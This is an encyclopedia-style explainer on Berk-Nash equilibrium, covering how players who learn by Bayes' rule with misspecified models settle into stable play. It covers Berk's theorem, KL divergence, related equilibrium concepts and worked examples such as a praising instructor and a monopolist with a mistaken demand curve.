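# Berk-Nash equilibrium: how players with wrong models of their world settle into stable play

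## Nash equilibrium, Bayesian learning and Berk's theorem of 1966

In game theory, a Berk-Nash equilibrium describes the stable behaviour of people who learn from experience but interpret it through a mistaken picture of the world. Suppose an instructor praises or criticises a student after each performance. The feedback has no effect, and each performance is an independent draw from the same bell curve. A student who has just done badly will therefore usually do better next time, and one who has just done well will usually do worse, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The instructor overlooks this. She assumes that the next performance equals the last one, plus the effect of her feedback, plus noise, and she tries to learn the effect from her records. Criticising good work hurts her reputation somewhat, so she mostly criticises after poor performances, and her records show improvement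 after criticism and decline after praise. She concludes that criticism works and praise harms, so she criticises more than she would if she knew the truth, and further teaching only gives her more records of the same kind.

Esponda and Pouzo (2016) analysed this case, which goes back to a story told by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and proposed the general concept in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player does what is best for her given her belief, and her belief is the best fit, among the hypotheses she can consider, to the data that the play produces. Those hypotheses may not include the true one. The concept is named after the mathematician John Nash and the statistician Robert Berk, who worked out in 1966 where a learner's beliefs end up when every hypothesis she considers is false.

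### Nash equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and payoffs that depend on what all of them do. In a football penalty kick, for example, the players are the kicker and the goalkeeper, and each picks a side. Suppose the kicker always scores if they pick different sides and never scores if they pick the same side.

A strategy is a complete plan that specifies an action for every situation the player could face. In the penalty kick, it is just a choice of side. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over these plans, such as diving left with probability 70 per cent and right with probability 30 per cent. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against particular strategies of the others. If the keeper dives left 70 per cent of the time, the kicker's best response is always to shoot right, which scores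 70 per cent of the time.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined an equilibrium point as a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to all the others. In the penalty kick, no pair of fixed sides is an equilibrium, because one player would always want to switch. If both randomise evenly, the kicker scores half the time whichever side either player picks, so neither can gain by changing. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure (non-random) strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise. The proof links each combination of strategies to the set of combinations that are best responses to it, then uses a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani to show that some combination belongs to its own set. A game can also have several equilibria, such as everyone driving on the left and everyone driving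 on the right.

Nash's definition does not mention beliefs, but it is easy to restate in terms of them. A player plays a best response if she correctly predicts what the others will do and maximises her payoff given that prediction. According to Esponda and Pouzo, Nash and Berk-Nash equilibrium both require players to choose optimally given their beliefs, but Nash equilibrium also requires their beliefs about the consequences of their actions to be correct. The instructor chooses optimally given incorrect beliefs, and so meets only the first requirement.

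### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

In a game with several moves, a player may have to act without knowing everything that has happened so far, so she needs a belief about where in the game she stands. This belief state is a probability distribution over the game's hidden state. It differs from a belief about how the world works, which is what the instructor gets wrong. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium specifies both strategies and belief states. Each player must choose optimally at every point where she could have to move, given her belief state there. As long as play follows the equilibrium, she must also revise that belief state by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, set out below).

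The versions of the concept differ over beliefs off path, meaning after moves that the equilibrium strategies rule out. Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, illustrate the difference with three firms. A firm that invests earns the number of investing firms minus 3/2, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. Firms A and B decide at the same time, and firm C then decides after seeing B's choice but not A's. In equilibrium all three invest and earn 3/2 each. If C instead sees B stay out, Bayes' rule can't determine C's belief about A, because the event has probability zero in equilibrium and the rule would require dividing by zero. C gains 1/2 by investing if A invested and loses 1/2 if A stayed out, so it invests only if it thinks the probability that A invested is at least 1/2. In sequential equilibrium, a strict concept that David Kreps and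 Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, C has to treat B's move as a mistake by B alone and go on believing that A invested. Under Merotto and Wolitzky's looser definition, C may suspect that a shock hit both A and B, and may stay out.

Watson (2025) notes in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* that the standard definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole gave in 1991, covers only a limited class of games, and that some applied articles use the concept without defining it. The weakest version puts no limits on what players believe at points in the game that equilibrium play never reaches, so a player can treat an opponent's unexpected move as evidence about a fact the opponent never observed.

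Even in that weak version, the players know the rules, the probabilities of chance events and the strategies in use, and they are uncertain only about what they have not seen. Nash equilibrium likewise assumes correct beliefs without explaining how players form them. One natural answer is that players learn them by playing, but whether that works depends on what they are able to learn.

### Bayes' rule over a set of hypotheses

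Consider someone who watches a coin and wants to know its chance of heads. She starts with a set of hypotheses, each labelled by a number θ, the parameter, which here is the chance of heads. This set is her subjective model. Her belief is a probability distribution over the parameters, and after each toss she revises it by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ = (old belief in θ × probability of the observation under θ) ÷ (the sum of these products over all hypotheses)

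The arithmetic is simpler in odds. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under them. With hypotheses 0.6 and 0.3, a head doubles the odds in favour of 0.6, since 0.6/0.3 = 2, and a tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or 4/7. If she starts at even odds, two heads and a tail bring the odds to 16 to 7 in favour of 0.6.

Bayes' rule updates a hypothesis's probability by multiplying it, so a hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the hypothesis that predicts the data least poorly gains probability even when all of them predict it poorly. The rule therefore compares hypotheses with each other without testing whether any of them is good.

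A subjective model is correctly specified if it contains the true process and misspecified if it does not. If the coin is fair and the observer considers only the probabilities 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, her model is misspecified, and more tosses will not add 0.5 to it. A model with a continuum of hypotheses can still be misspecified. The instructor considers every possible size of effect for praise and for criticism, but all his hypotheses are false because they all assume that the next performance builds on the last. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, attribute misspecified models to psychological biases such as overconfidence and to deliberate simplification by people who find the true environment too complex to represent.

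### Kullback-Leibler divergence

To find out which false hypothesis wins, one needs a measure of how badly each fits. The measure that fits Bayes' rule is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the true distribution of an observation y and Q the hypothesised one, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible observations and log is the natural logarithm. It is the average, over what really happens, of the log of the ratio between the true probability and the hypothesised one. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the hypothesis rules out something that does happen. For a coin with true chance of heads p and hypothesised chance θ, the formula becomes

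KL(p‖θ) = p log(p/θ) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − θ)]

A fair coin, with p = 0.5, gives the following values. The last column assumes equal initial beliefs and 100 tosses that split evenly.

| Hypothesis θ | KL divergence | Odds of 0.6 against θ after 50 heads and 50 tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 | about 230,000 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | about 790 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | – |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | about 2 × 10²¹ to 1 |

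KL divergence is asymmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. A fair coin has divergence 0.51 from the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 0.9, while a coin whose chance of heads is 0.9 has divergence 0.37 from the hypothesis that it is fair. The hypothesis numerically closest to the truth also doesn't always have the smallest divergence. If the true chance of heads is 0.1, the hypothesis 0.01 is closer than 0.2, but its divergence is 0.144, compared with 0.037 for 0.2. Its divergence is larger because an observer who expects heads one time in a hundred is badly surprised each time it occurs, and it occurs one time in ten.

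### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that as observations accumulate, belief concentrates on the set of parameters that minimise KL divergence from the truth. This is the best-fit set, which he called the asymptotic carrier. If the model is correctly specified, the true parameter has zero divergence, so the learner finds it or another parameter that gives every observation its true probability. When the model is misspecified, every hypothesis is false, and belief concentrates on those with the smallest divergence. For example, an observer who watches repeated tosses of a fair coin, but considers only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as possible chances of heads, becomes certain that the chance is 0.6.

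For two hypotheses the argument takes a few lines, which Esponda and Pouzo set out. After t observations, the odds of θ₂ against θ₁ equal the initial odds times the product of t likelihood ratios, one per observation. Taking logs turns the product into a sum. Now divide both probabilities in each ratio by the true probability of the observation, which changes nothing, and the sum splits into two, one for each hypothesis. By the law of large numbers, the average term in each of these sums converges to the KL divergence of the hypothesis it belongs to. For large t, therefore,

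log odds of θ₂ against θ₁ ≈ t × [KL of θ₁ − KL of θ₂]

and the odds themselves grow or shrink exponentially. With the fair coin, the gap between 0.3 and 0.6 is about 0.067 per toss. The same number comes straight from the odds: half the tosses multiply them by 2 and half by 4/7, and the average of log 2 and log 4/7 is 0.067. At that rate the odds in favour of 0.6 double about every ten tosses. Any starting belief that gives 0.6 some weight, however little, gives way in the end.

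With a continuum of hypotheses, a vast number of slightly worse ones might together outweigh a few good ones. In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo rule this out under some regularity conditions. The parameter set must be closed and bounded, the probabilities must vary continuously with the parameter, no hypothesis may depart too far from the truth in the probability it gives to any observation, and the initial belief must put weight everywhere. The averages then converge for all parameters at once. Belief in any closed set of parameters outside the best-fit set shrinks exponentially, because the divergence there exceeds the minimum by at least some fixed amount, while parameters close to the best fit start with positive weight and lose ground more slowly.

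Berk's result is fairly robust. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended it to models that no finite list of parameters can describe. It also doesn't depend much on the learner being Bayesian, since Halbert White showed in 1982 that maximum likelihood, a standard non-Bayesian method, converges to the same parameters.

The winning hypothesis need not be a good one. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009), a post on the statistics blog Three-Toed Sloth, gives an example. The data come in equal parts from two bell curves, centred at −1 and +1, each with variance 1. The learner assumes a single bell curve with variance 1 and tries to learn its mean. She becomes certain that the mean is 0, which is right, but remains certain that the variance is 1, although the variance in her data approaches 2. A practising statistician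 would compare the fitted model with the data and see at once that something was wrong. Bayes' rule does not include that check, so a learner who only applies the rule never makes it.

### When several hypotheses fit equally well

Berk's theorem confines belief to the best-fit set but doesn't determine how belief behaves within it. Suppose a coin is fair and the observer considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.25 and 0.75. Both have divergence 0.144, so they fit equally well. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by three and each tail divides them by three, so the odds equal the initial odds times 3 to the power of heads minus tails. The log odds move up or down by log 3 with equal probability, so they follow a random walk without drift.

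Such a walk reaches every height and every depth, and it returns to its starting point infinitely often. A lead of ten heads is unremarkable after a hundred tosses, yet an observer who started with even odds would then put the odds that the coin favours heads at 59,049 to 1. Some time later she will be just as sure that it favours tails. Whatever initial weights she gave the two hypotheses, her belief in each repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to one and arbitrarily close to zero. Berk gave this example himself and concluded from it that belief need not converge in any sense within the asymptotic carrier.

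Oddly, with equal initial weights this observer starts by correctly predicting heads with probability one half, and then learning moves her away from that prediction. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that a learner who updates more slowly does better. This learner moves only a fraction of the way from her old belief to the one Bayes' rule recommends, and the fraction shrinks as observations accumulate, for instance as 1/n after n of them. Her predictions converge to the mixture of hypotheses closest to the truth, whereas a Bayesian's converge to the closest single hypothesis. For the fair coin, an equal mixture of 0.25 and 0.75 gives the true probability, so she ends up predicting one half. She would also do so with the hypotheses 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, while the Bayesian would settle on 0.6. Bayes' rule is guaranteed to make the best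 use of the evidence only if one of the hypotheses is true.

Another kind of tie arises when several parameters give every observation the same probability. With finitely many such parameters, the odds between them never change, because no observation distinguishes them. With a continuum of them, Jin (2026) proves in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* that belief can still shift towards some over others. In Jin's example, a worker with a stalled career tries to explain it by her ability q and her circumstances c. The record fits perfectly if q is zero, whatever c is, and also at one isolated point where q is positive and c exactly cancels it. The first explanation requires only q to take a particular value, while the second requires both q and c to do so, so many more parameters near the first fit almost as well. The worker comes to blame herself, though the data support both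 explanations equally. This tie is not caused by misspecification, since her model includes the true process.

### Why the usual proof of convergence does not apply

Economists who study learners with correct models often use a shorter argument to show that beliefs converge, one that doesn't need KL divergence. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, and Joseph Doob proved that a bounded martingale converges with probability one. A Bayesian's belief is a martingale from her own point of view, because if she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she ought to be more confident today. Her belief also lies between zero and one, so by this argument it should converge. The argument fails for the observer with hypotheses 0.25 and 0.75, whose belief does not converge.

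The martingale property is guaranteed only from her own point of view. Suppose she currently gives the hypothesis 0.75 a probability of 0.9 and the hypothesis 0.25 a probability of 0.1. She then calculates the probability of heads on the next toss as 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. A head would raise her belief in the first hypothesis to about 0.964, and a tail would lower it to 0.75. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, these average 0.9, as the martingale property requires. But the coin is fair, so heads and tails are equally likely, and her belief will fall on average to about 0.857.

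The "probability one" in Doob's theorem is also calculated from her own beliefs. She is sure that the long-run share of heads will be either a quarter or three quarters, and her beliefs would converge in either case. The actual share is one half, an event to which she gives probability zero, so the theorem does not guarantee that her beliefs will converge. This problem does not arise when the truth is one of finitely many hypotheses and she gives each a positive probability, because any event she considers certain then has a true probability of one. With a continuum of hypotheses, the argument can fail even for a correct model, as Esponda and Pouzo point out, because the true parameter may belong to an exceptional set to which her initial belief gives probability zero. Berk's approach avoids the problem by computing every average under the true distribution.

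### From watching to acting

The beliefs of Berk's observer don't affect the coin, but the instructor's beliefs affect her data because they determine which performances she criticises. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) notes that Berk's result applies directly to any fixed distribution of actions. It would therefore apply if she kept to a fixed rule, but the best-fitting belief would depend on the rule. Suppose performance is measured in standard deviations from the average. If she criticises everything below average and praises the rest, the best fit is that criticism adds 0.80 to the next performance and praise takes away 0.80. If she praises only performances more than one standard deviation above average and criticises the rest, the best-fitting effects become a gain of 0.29 from criticism and a loss of 1.53 from praise. Changing her belief changes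 her rule, which in turn changes the belief that fits best, so the two must be worked out together.

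## Equilibria with mistaken beliefs before 2016

Since the early 1970s, economists have studied beliefs and behaviour that sustain each other, as the instructor's do. In 1973 Frank Hahn argued that equilibrium requires learning to be "exhausted", which Esponda and Pouzo explain as meaning that new data no longer lead people to revise their theories. Hahn's condition doesn't require the theories to be true.

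### Firms with wrong theories of demand

In an unpublished paper of the same year, Kenneth Arrow and Jerry Green distinguished the objective game, with its true rules, from the game as the players understand it. They asked when an equilibrium could exist, what properties it would have, and whether people who start with other beliefs would learn their way to it. In their equilibrium, people must correctly anticipate the whole distribution of outcomes, not just its average. Esponda and Pouzo point out that Arrow and Green did not prove that an equilibrium exists or that learning leads to one, and that their framework allows fewer kinds of error than Berk-Nash equilibrium does.

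In 1975 Alan Kirman studied firms that hold a wrong theory of their market. A typical error is for a firm to think its sales depend only on its own price, when they also depend on its competitors' prices. In *Bayesian learning in mis-specified models*, Schinkel, Tuinstra and Vermeulen (2000) studied sellers who hold this belief and learn by Bayes' rule.

A small example shows how such an error can survive. Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells on average 12 − 2p + q units, where p is its own price and q is the other firm's. Each firm believes instead that its sales are a − bp plus noise, and tries to learn a and b. In the Nash equilibrium, both charge 4 and sell 8 units on average. If both charge 6 instead, each sells 6 units on average. This exactly fits the belief that average sales are 12 − p, and 6 is the best price for a firm with that belief. If one firm cut its price to 4.5,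 its average profit would rise from 36 to 40.5, but it expects a fall to 33.75, so it doesn't make the cut.

Other values of a and b support any other price between 0 and 12 in the same way, so in this market Hahn's condition alone rules out very little. Changes in price might not expose the error either. If the two firms happened to change their prices by the same amount at the same time, each would lose one sale for every unit it added to its price, as the belief predicts.

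*Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) showed that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand can switch between prices forever. Suppose she can charge a low price or a high one, and true demand falls more steeply with price than any demand curve she considers. At the low price she sells a lot. The curve that best fits those sales understates how many customers she would lose by charging more, so she raises the price. Sales are then far lower than she expected. The curves that fit the new data put demand lower overall and imply that the low price earns more, so she goes back to it. A long enough run at either price makes the other look better, so neither is a steady state.

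### Self-confirming equilibrium

The two firms that charge 6 are wrong only about prices they never charge. Game theorists have a general concept for equilibria with errors of this kind. Pierpaolo Battigalli developed a version in 1987, and *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) gave the concept its name. As in Nash equilibrium, each player chooses a best response to her beliefs, but those beliefs have to be correct only on path, meaning about what happens when everyone follows the equilibrium.

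To state this formally, let Q(y | x) be the true probability of outcome y when a player takes action x, given how the others play, and let Q̂(y | x) be the probability she believes. A combination of strategies is a self-confirming equilibrium if every player has a belief Q̂ such that

- every action she takes with positive probability maximises her expected payoff under Q̂, and
- Q̂(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every outcome y and every action x that she takes with positive probability.

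Nash equilibrium also requires the equality for the actions she doesn't take. If players have private information, the conditions must hold for each signal a player may receive.

A game adapted from *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) shows the difference. A peasant can eat his seed corn, which is worth 1 to him, or plant it and harvest 4. If he plants, the ruler decides how much of the crop to take. Suppose she intends to take 1, which would leave him 3, but he believes she would take everything. He eats the corn. Since there is never a harvest, he never finds out what she would have done, and he keeps his mistaken belief however often they play. These strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, because planting is his best response to her actual intention.

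Still, an observer who saw only the eaten corn couldn't tell that the peasant's beliefs were wrong, since a peasant with correct beliefs would also eat it if the ruler meant to take everything. With more players, self-confirming equilibrium can produce outcomes that no Nash equilibrium allows. Suppose one peasant lives in a northern valley and another in a southern valley. If someone plants, the ruler hears of it but doesn't learn where, and she can send soldiers to only one valley, where they seize the whole crop. Each peasant believes the soldiers would come to his own valley, so both eat their corn and neither finds out whether he is right. In a Nash equilibrium, both would have to predict the ruler's strategy correctly. But a peasant prefers eating only if the soldiers would come to him with probability at least 3/4, and that can't be true of both valleys.

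Fudenberg and Levine call a false belief about off-path events a "superstition" and contrast two effects it can have. Suppose a ruler takes the whole crop in wartime and one unit in peacetime, and war breaks out half the time. Peasants plant because they expect to keep 1.5 units on average. An adviser notices that the ruler collects 4 units when the tax is high and 1 when it is low, and recommends a high tax every year. The peasants stop planting and revenue falls to zero, so the ruler discovers the mistake. This is an example of the economist Robert Lucas's critique that a relationship estimated under one policy may break down under another. A peasant's false belief that planting won't pay lasts longer, because it stops him from planting and finding out that he is wrong. A patient peasant might plant once to see what happens, so the equilibrium depends on players not experimenting much.

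Self-confirming equilibrium doesn't require anyone to have a misspecified model. The peasant may well think it possible that the ruler would take only 1, and a single harvest could change his mind. The instructor, by contrast, sees the result every time she gives feedback and still draws the wrong conclusion.

### Neglecting what other players know

In the 2000s several economists defined equilibria for people who misread the evidence they have. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) starts from the winner's curse. In laboratory auctions for an object that is worth the same to everyone, but whose exact value nobody knows, the winner often pays more than it is worth. One explanation is that she fails to infer from the others' lower bids that their information about the object was less favorable than hers.

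In a cursed equilibrium, each player correctly predicts how often the others take each action, but underestimates how far those actions depend on what they know. Call a player's private information her type. Let t be her own type, s the types of the others, p(s | t) the probability of s given t, and σ(a | s) the probability that the others take actions a when their types are s. Averaged over their types, they take actions a with probability

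σ̄(a | t) = Σ p(s | t) σ(a | s)

where the sum runs over s. A player who is cursed to degree χ, a number between 0 and 1, believes that others of type s take actions a with probability

χ σ̄(a | t) + (1 − χ) σ(a | s)

In a χ-cursed equilibrium, every player's strategy maximises her expected payoff under this belief. When χ = 0, it is Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the standard extension of Nash equilibrium to games with private information. When χ = 1, players are fully cursed and see no connection between what others do and what those others know.

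Eyster and Rabin illustrate this with a used car on sale for $1,000. It is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. Only the seller knows which it is, so he sells only if it is a lemon. A buyer with correct beliefs therefore refuses. A χ-cursed buyer thinks a car on offer is good with probability χ/2, which makes it worth $1,500χ to her on average. If χ is above 2/3, she agrees to buy and gets only lemons.

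Cursedness can also make a buyer too cautious. In another of their examples, a raider makes an offer for a firm whose book value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The firm knows the value and accepts any offer above it. Suppose the firm is worth three times its book value to the raider. If she offers b, the firms that accept have an average book value of b/2 and are worth 1.5b to her on average. Her average profit per purchase is 0.5b, so she should offer 1. A fully cursed raider thinks a firm that accepts is worth 1.5 to her on average, whatever she offers. She maximises b(1.5 − b) and offers 0.75, because she doesn't see that a higher offer would attract better firms.

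The cursed raider knows the average value of all firms, including those she failed to buy. Esponda (2008), in *Behavioral Equilibrium in Economies with Adverse Selection*, put the belief about values under the same discipline as the belief about behaviour. His naive players also ignore the information in others' actions, but what they believe about values has to fit the equilibrium too. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Supplement to “Berk–Nash Equilibrium”*, write out the condition for a buyer who always sees the seller's asking price A but sees the value V only when she buys. An offer x* is a naive behavioural equilibrium if x = x* maximises

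Pr(A ≤ x) × (E[V | A ≤ x*] − x)

The buyer assumes that what she buys at any other offer x would have the same average value as what she has bought at x*.

At an offer of 0.75, the raider buys firms with an average book value of 0.375, worth 1.125 to her. She thinks she would get equally good firms at lower offers, so she cuts her offer to half of 1.125, or 0.5625. She then gets worse firms and cuts again. Each round lowers the offer by a quarter, so no positive offer is stable and trade dies out, although an offer of 1 would have earned her 0.5 on average. Contrary to earlier work, Esponda found that naive players can worsen the effects of adverse selection, the tendency of the worst goods to be the ones on sale.

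### Analogy-based expectation equilibrium

Philippe Jehiel's players lump different situations together. He introduced the concept in 2005 for games in which players move in turn and have no private information, and he and Frédéric Koessler extended it to private information in 2008. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, gives a definition that covers both. Each player sorts the situations in which others act into analogy classes. She knows how often each action occurs in a class as a whole, and she expects that same mixture in every situation within it. If P(c) is the probability that play reaches situation c, and σ(c) is the true distribution of actions there, her expectation for the class α is

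β(α) = Σ P(c) σ(c) ÷ Σ P(c)

where both sums run over the situations c in α. In an analogy-based expectation equilibrium every player chooses a best response to these expectations, and the expectations are correct averages of how people actually play. Common situations get more weight, so a player tends to extrapolate from them to rare ones. If every class contains a single situation, her expectations are simply correct.

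The following example fits a pair of games that Jehiel describes. Two ice-cream sellers each choose between the beach and the park. In the morning, a seller earns 2 in the park whatever her rival does, while at the beach she earns 3 if she is alone and 0 if she is not. In the afternoon, the payoffs for the two places are swapped. Each seller knows the time of day, but has learned only that her rival spends half her shifts in each place. She therefore expects to earn 1.5 at the beach in the morning and chooses the park, and in the afternoon she chooses the beach. Her rival reasons the same way, so each does spend half her shifts in each place. Both earn 2 on every shift, as they expected, and neither notices that the beach is always empty in the morning.

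Jehiel suggests that people might use coarse classes because the statistics that reach them are already aggregated, because some features of a situation stand out more than others, or because they simplify to have less to learn. In applications the modeller usually chooses the classes, and Eyster and Rabin note that the predictions depend crucially on that choice. Their own theory needs only the number χ, and its fully cursed case corresponds to one particular choice of classes.

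### The missing link to Berk

Each of these definitions assumes one particular error, so an economist who wanted to study a different error had to invent another concept. None covers the instructor. She isn't in a self-confirming equilibrium, because her beliefs are wrong about the feedback she actually gives, and her mistake doesn't concern what other players know or how they behave.

The accounts of learning behind the concepts were also incomplete. Eyster and Rabin suggested that people who see past bids, but not what the objects were worth, might end up fully cursed. They did not check this in a formal model, and they doubted that a similar story could justify values of χ between 0 and 1. Jehiel showed that analogy-based expectation equilibria are the steady states of a process in which new players learn from aggregate statistics, but left open when that process converges. A more general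 theory would have to predict, for any set of hypotheses, true or false, which ones a learner's own data would lead her to believe. Berk had solved that problem in 1966 for data that the learner doesn't influence, but none of these concepts was based on his theorem.

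## The 2016 definition, with two worked examples

Like Arrow and Green, Esponda and Pouzo start from the objective game and the game as the players understand it. They then use Berk's theorem to work out which hypotheses the players will come to believe, out of those they consider. To study a new kind of error, an economist only has to write down the hypotheses that people who make that error can consider.

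### The definition

In each round of the objective game, chance draws a state of the world and a private signal for each player from a fixed probability distribution. Each player sees her own signal s and chooses an action x. She then observes a consequence y, such as her sales, which can depend on her action, the other players' actions and the state. Her payoff π(x, y) depends only on x and y. She knows this payoff function but has to learn how likely each consequence is.

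Her strategy σ(x | s) gives the probability of each action after each signal. Let σ alone denote all the players' strategies together, and let Qσ(y | s, x) be the true probability that she observes y after seeing s and taking x. The notation includes σ because this probability usually depends on what the others do.

Each parameter θ in her subjective model Θ now stands for a complete hypothesis, Qθ(y | s, x), about the same probabilities. The hypotheses need not include the other players. For the two firms that think their sales depend only on their own price p, θ is a pair of numbers (a, b), and the hypothesis is that average sales are a − bp.

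How well a hypothesis fits depends on what the player does, since her actions determine what she sees. Esponda and Pouzo therefore use a weighted version of KL divergence:

K(σ, θ) = Σ p(s) σ(x | s) KL(Qσ(· | s, x) ‖ Qθ(· | s, x))

The sum runs over her signals and actions, and p(s) is the probability of signal s. The formula weights the ordinary KL divergence for each signal-action pair by how often that pair occurs, so errors about actions she never takes don't count. The best-fit set Θ(σ) contains the parameters that minimize K(σ, θ).

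When both firms charge 6, for example, every pair (a, b) with a − 6b = 6 fits a firm's sales perfectly. The best-fit set contains both the mistaken belief that average sales are 12 − p and 18 − 2p, which is how a firm's average sales really depend on its price while its rival charges 6.

A combination of strategies σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if every player has a belief μ over her parameters such that

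- every action she takes with positive probability after a signal maximises her expected payoff given μ and that signal, and
- μ gives probability one to the best-fit set Θ(σ).

If she considers several parameters possible, she averages their predictions, weighted by her belief. The same belief must justify every action she takes after every signal. Instead of the best-fit condition, Nash equilibrium requires her averaged prediction to equal Qσ.

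In the instructor example, both conditions can hold at once. Suppose she loses about 1.8 × s in reputation when she criticises a performance s standard deviations above average. If she criticises everything up to one standard deviation above average and praises the rest, the best-fitting effects are again 0.29 for criticism and −1.53 for praise, so she thinks that criticising instead of praising is worth about 1.8. That equals the reputation loss at exactly one standard deviation, so this is her best cutoff given her belief, and her strategy and belief form an equilibrium.

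### Full optimisation over a limited set

Players in a Berk-Nash equilibrium update by Bayes' rule and choose the best action given their beliefs. Their rationality is bounded only in that Θ may not contain the truth. In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo describe these players as "optimizing within a constrained class of subjective models". They add that most of the theory also holds for other rules for choosing actions based on beliefs, as long as a small change in belief can't make a completely new action acceptable.

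A simpler model would assume outright that the instructor believes criticism works, which in this framework means giving her a Θ with a single parameter and nothing to learn. Economists have often modelled mistaken beliefs this way, but Esponda and Pouzo object that a belief observed in one setting may be a poor guide to beliefs in another. If a school required the instructor to choose between praise and criticism by tossing a coin, she would find no effect of either in her records and would stop believing in both. Unlike a model with a fixed belief, a model in which she overlooks regression to the mean would predict this change, because the oversight stays the same while the belief changes with the data.

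The economist still has to choose Θ, and the predictions depend on that choice, much as those of analogy-based expectation equilibrium depend on the choice of analogy classes. The advantage is that this assumption is explicit and everything else follows from it.

### A monopolist with too flat a demand curve

Esponda and Pouzo's main numerical example is based on Nyarko's monopolist, who switches between two prices forever. She has no costs and can charge 2 or 10. On average she sells 34 units at a price of 2, earning 68, and 2 units at a price of 10, earning 20, so she would do best to charge 2 every time.

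She believes her sales are a − bp plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. She considers intercepts a from 33 to 40 and slopes b from 3 to 3.5. The line through the two true points has an intercept of 42 and a slope of 4, so both lie outside the ranges she considers.

For two normal distributions with variance 1, the KL divergence is half the squared difference between their means. If she charges 10 with probability σ and 2 with probability 1 − σ, the weighted divergence is therefore

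K = ½ (1 − σ) (34 − (a − 2b))² + ½ σ (2 − (a − 10b))²

and finding the best fit amounts to fitting a line by weighted least squares, within the limits on a and b.

If she always charges 2, only the first term counts, and it is zero when a − 2b = 34. Since a can't exceed 40 and b can't be less than 3, the only solution is (40, 3). This pair predicts her sales at the low price exactly. But it also predicts sales of 10 units at the high price, for revenue of 100, so she would rather charge 10.

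If she always charges 10, only the second term counts, and it is zero for every pair (a, b) with a − 10b = 2, from (33, 3.1) to (37, 3.5). Under these pairs, she would expect to sell 26.8 to 30 units at a price of 2, for revenue of 53.6 to 60, compared with the 20 she earns now. She would therefore rather charge 2, however she divides her belief among the pairs.

In equilibrium she must therefore charge both prices, and she will do so only if they seem equally profitable. This requires 2(a − 2b) = 10(a − 10b), or a = 12b. When σ is small, the best fit has a at its upper limit of 40, because the true intercept is higher still. Setting the derivative of K with respect to b to zero then gives

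b = (3 + 92σ) ÷ (1 + 24σ)

With a = 40, the two prices seem equally profitable if b = 10/3. Substituting this value gives 3(3 + 92σ) = 10(1 + 24σ), which simplifies to 36σ = 1. She charges 10 with probability 1/36 and 2 with probability 35/36, and she is certain that (a, b) = (40, 10/3). The table shows why no other probability works.

| Probability of charging 10 | Best-fitting average sales | Revenue she expects at 2 | Revenue she expects at 10 |
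|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 − 3p | 68 | 100 |
| 1/100 | 40 − 3.16p | 67.4 | 83.9 |
| 1/36 | 40 − 3.33p | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 1/16 | 40 − 3.5p | 66 | 50 |
| 1/2 | 39 − 3.5p | 64 | 40 |
| 1 | between 33 − 3.1p and 37 − 3.5p | 53.6 to 60 | 20 |

The slope changes quickly at first because the line 40 − 3p overestimates sales at the high price by 8 units, and squaring gives an error that large a lot of weight even when it is rare. The high price looks better than the low price when the seller charges it less than 1/36 of the time, and worse when the seller charges it more often.

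Her equilibrium belief is wrong about demand at both prices she charges. She expects to sell 33.33 units at a price of 2 and 6.67 at a price of 10, while the true averages are 34 and 2. But she predicts her average revenue exactly. She expects 66.67 from either price, and her true average across the two is (35 × 68 + 20) ÷ 36, which is also 66.67.

This match follows from how she fits the slope. The derivative of K with respect to b is zero when her errors about sales, each multiplied by the price and by how often she charges it, add up to zero. Price times sales is revenue, so her errors about revenue cancel out. Her errors about sales would also cancel out if she could adjust the intercept, but it is fixed at 40, so on average she expects to sell 32.59 units and actually sells 33.11.

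Esponda and Pouzo point out that fitting average sales would therefore give the wrong answer. If the definition required only that she forecast average sales correctly, she could charge 10 with any probability from 1/8 to 1/2, a range that excludes 1/36. The Bayesian learner is drawn to 1/36 only because KL divergence measures the misfit at each price separately before averaging.

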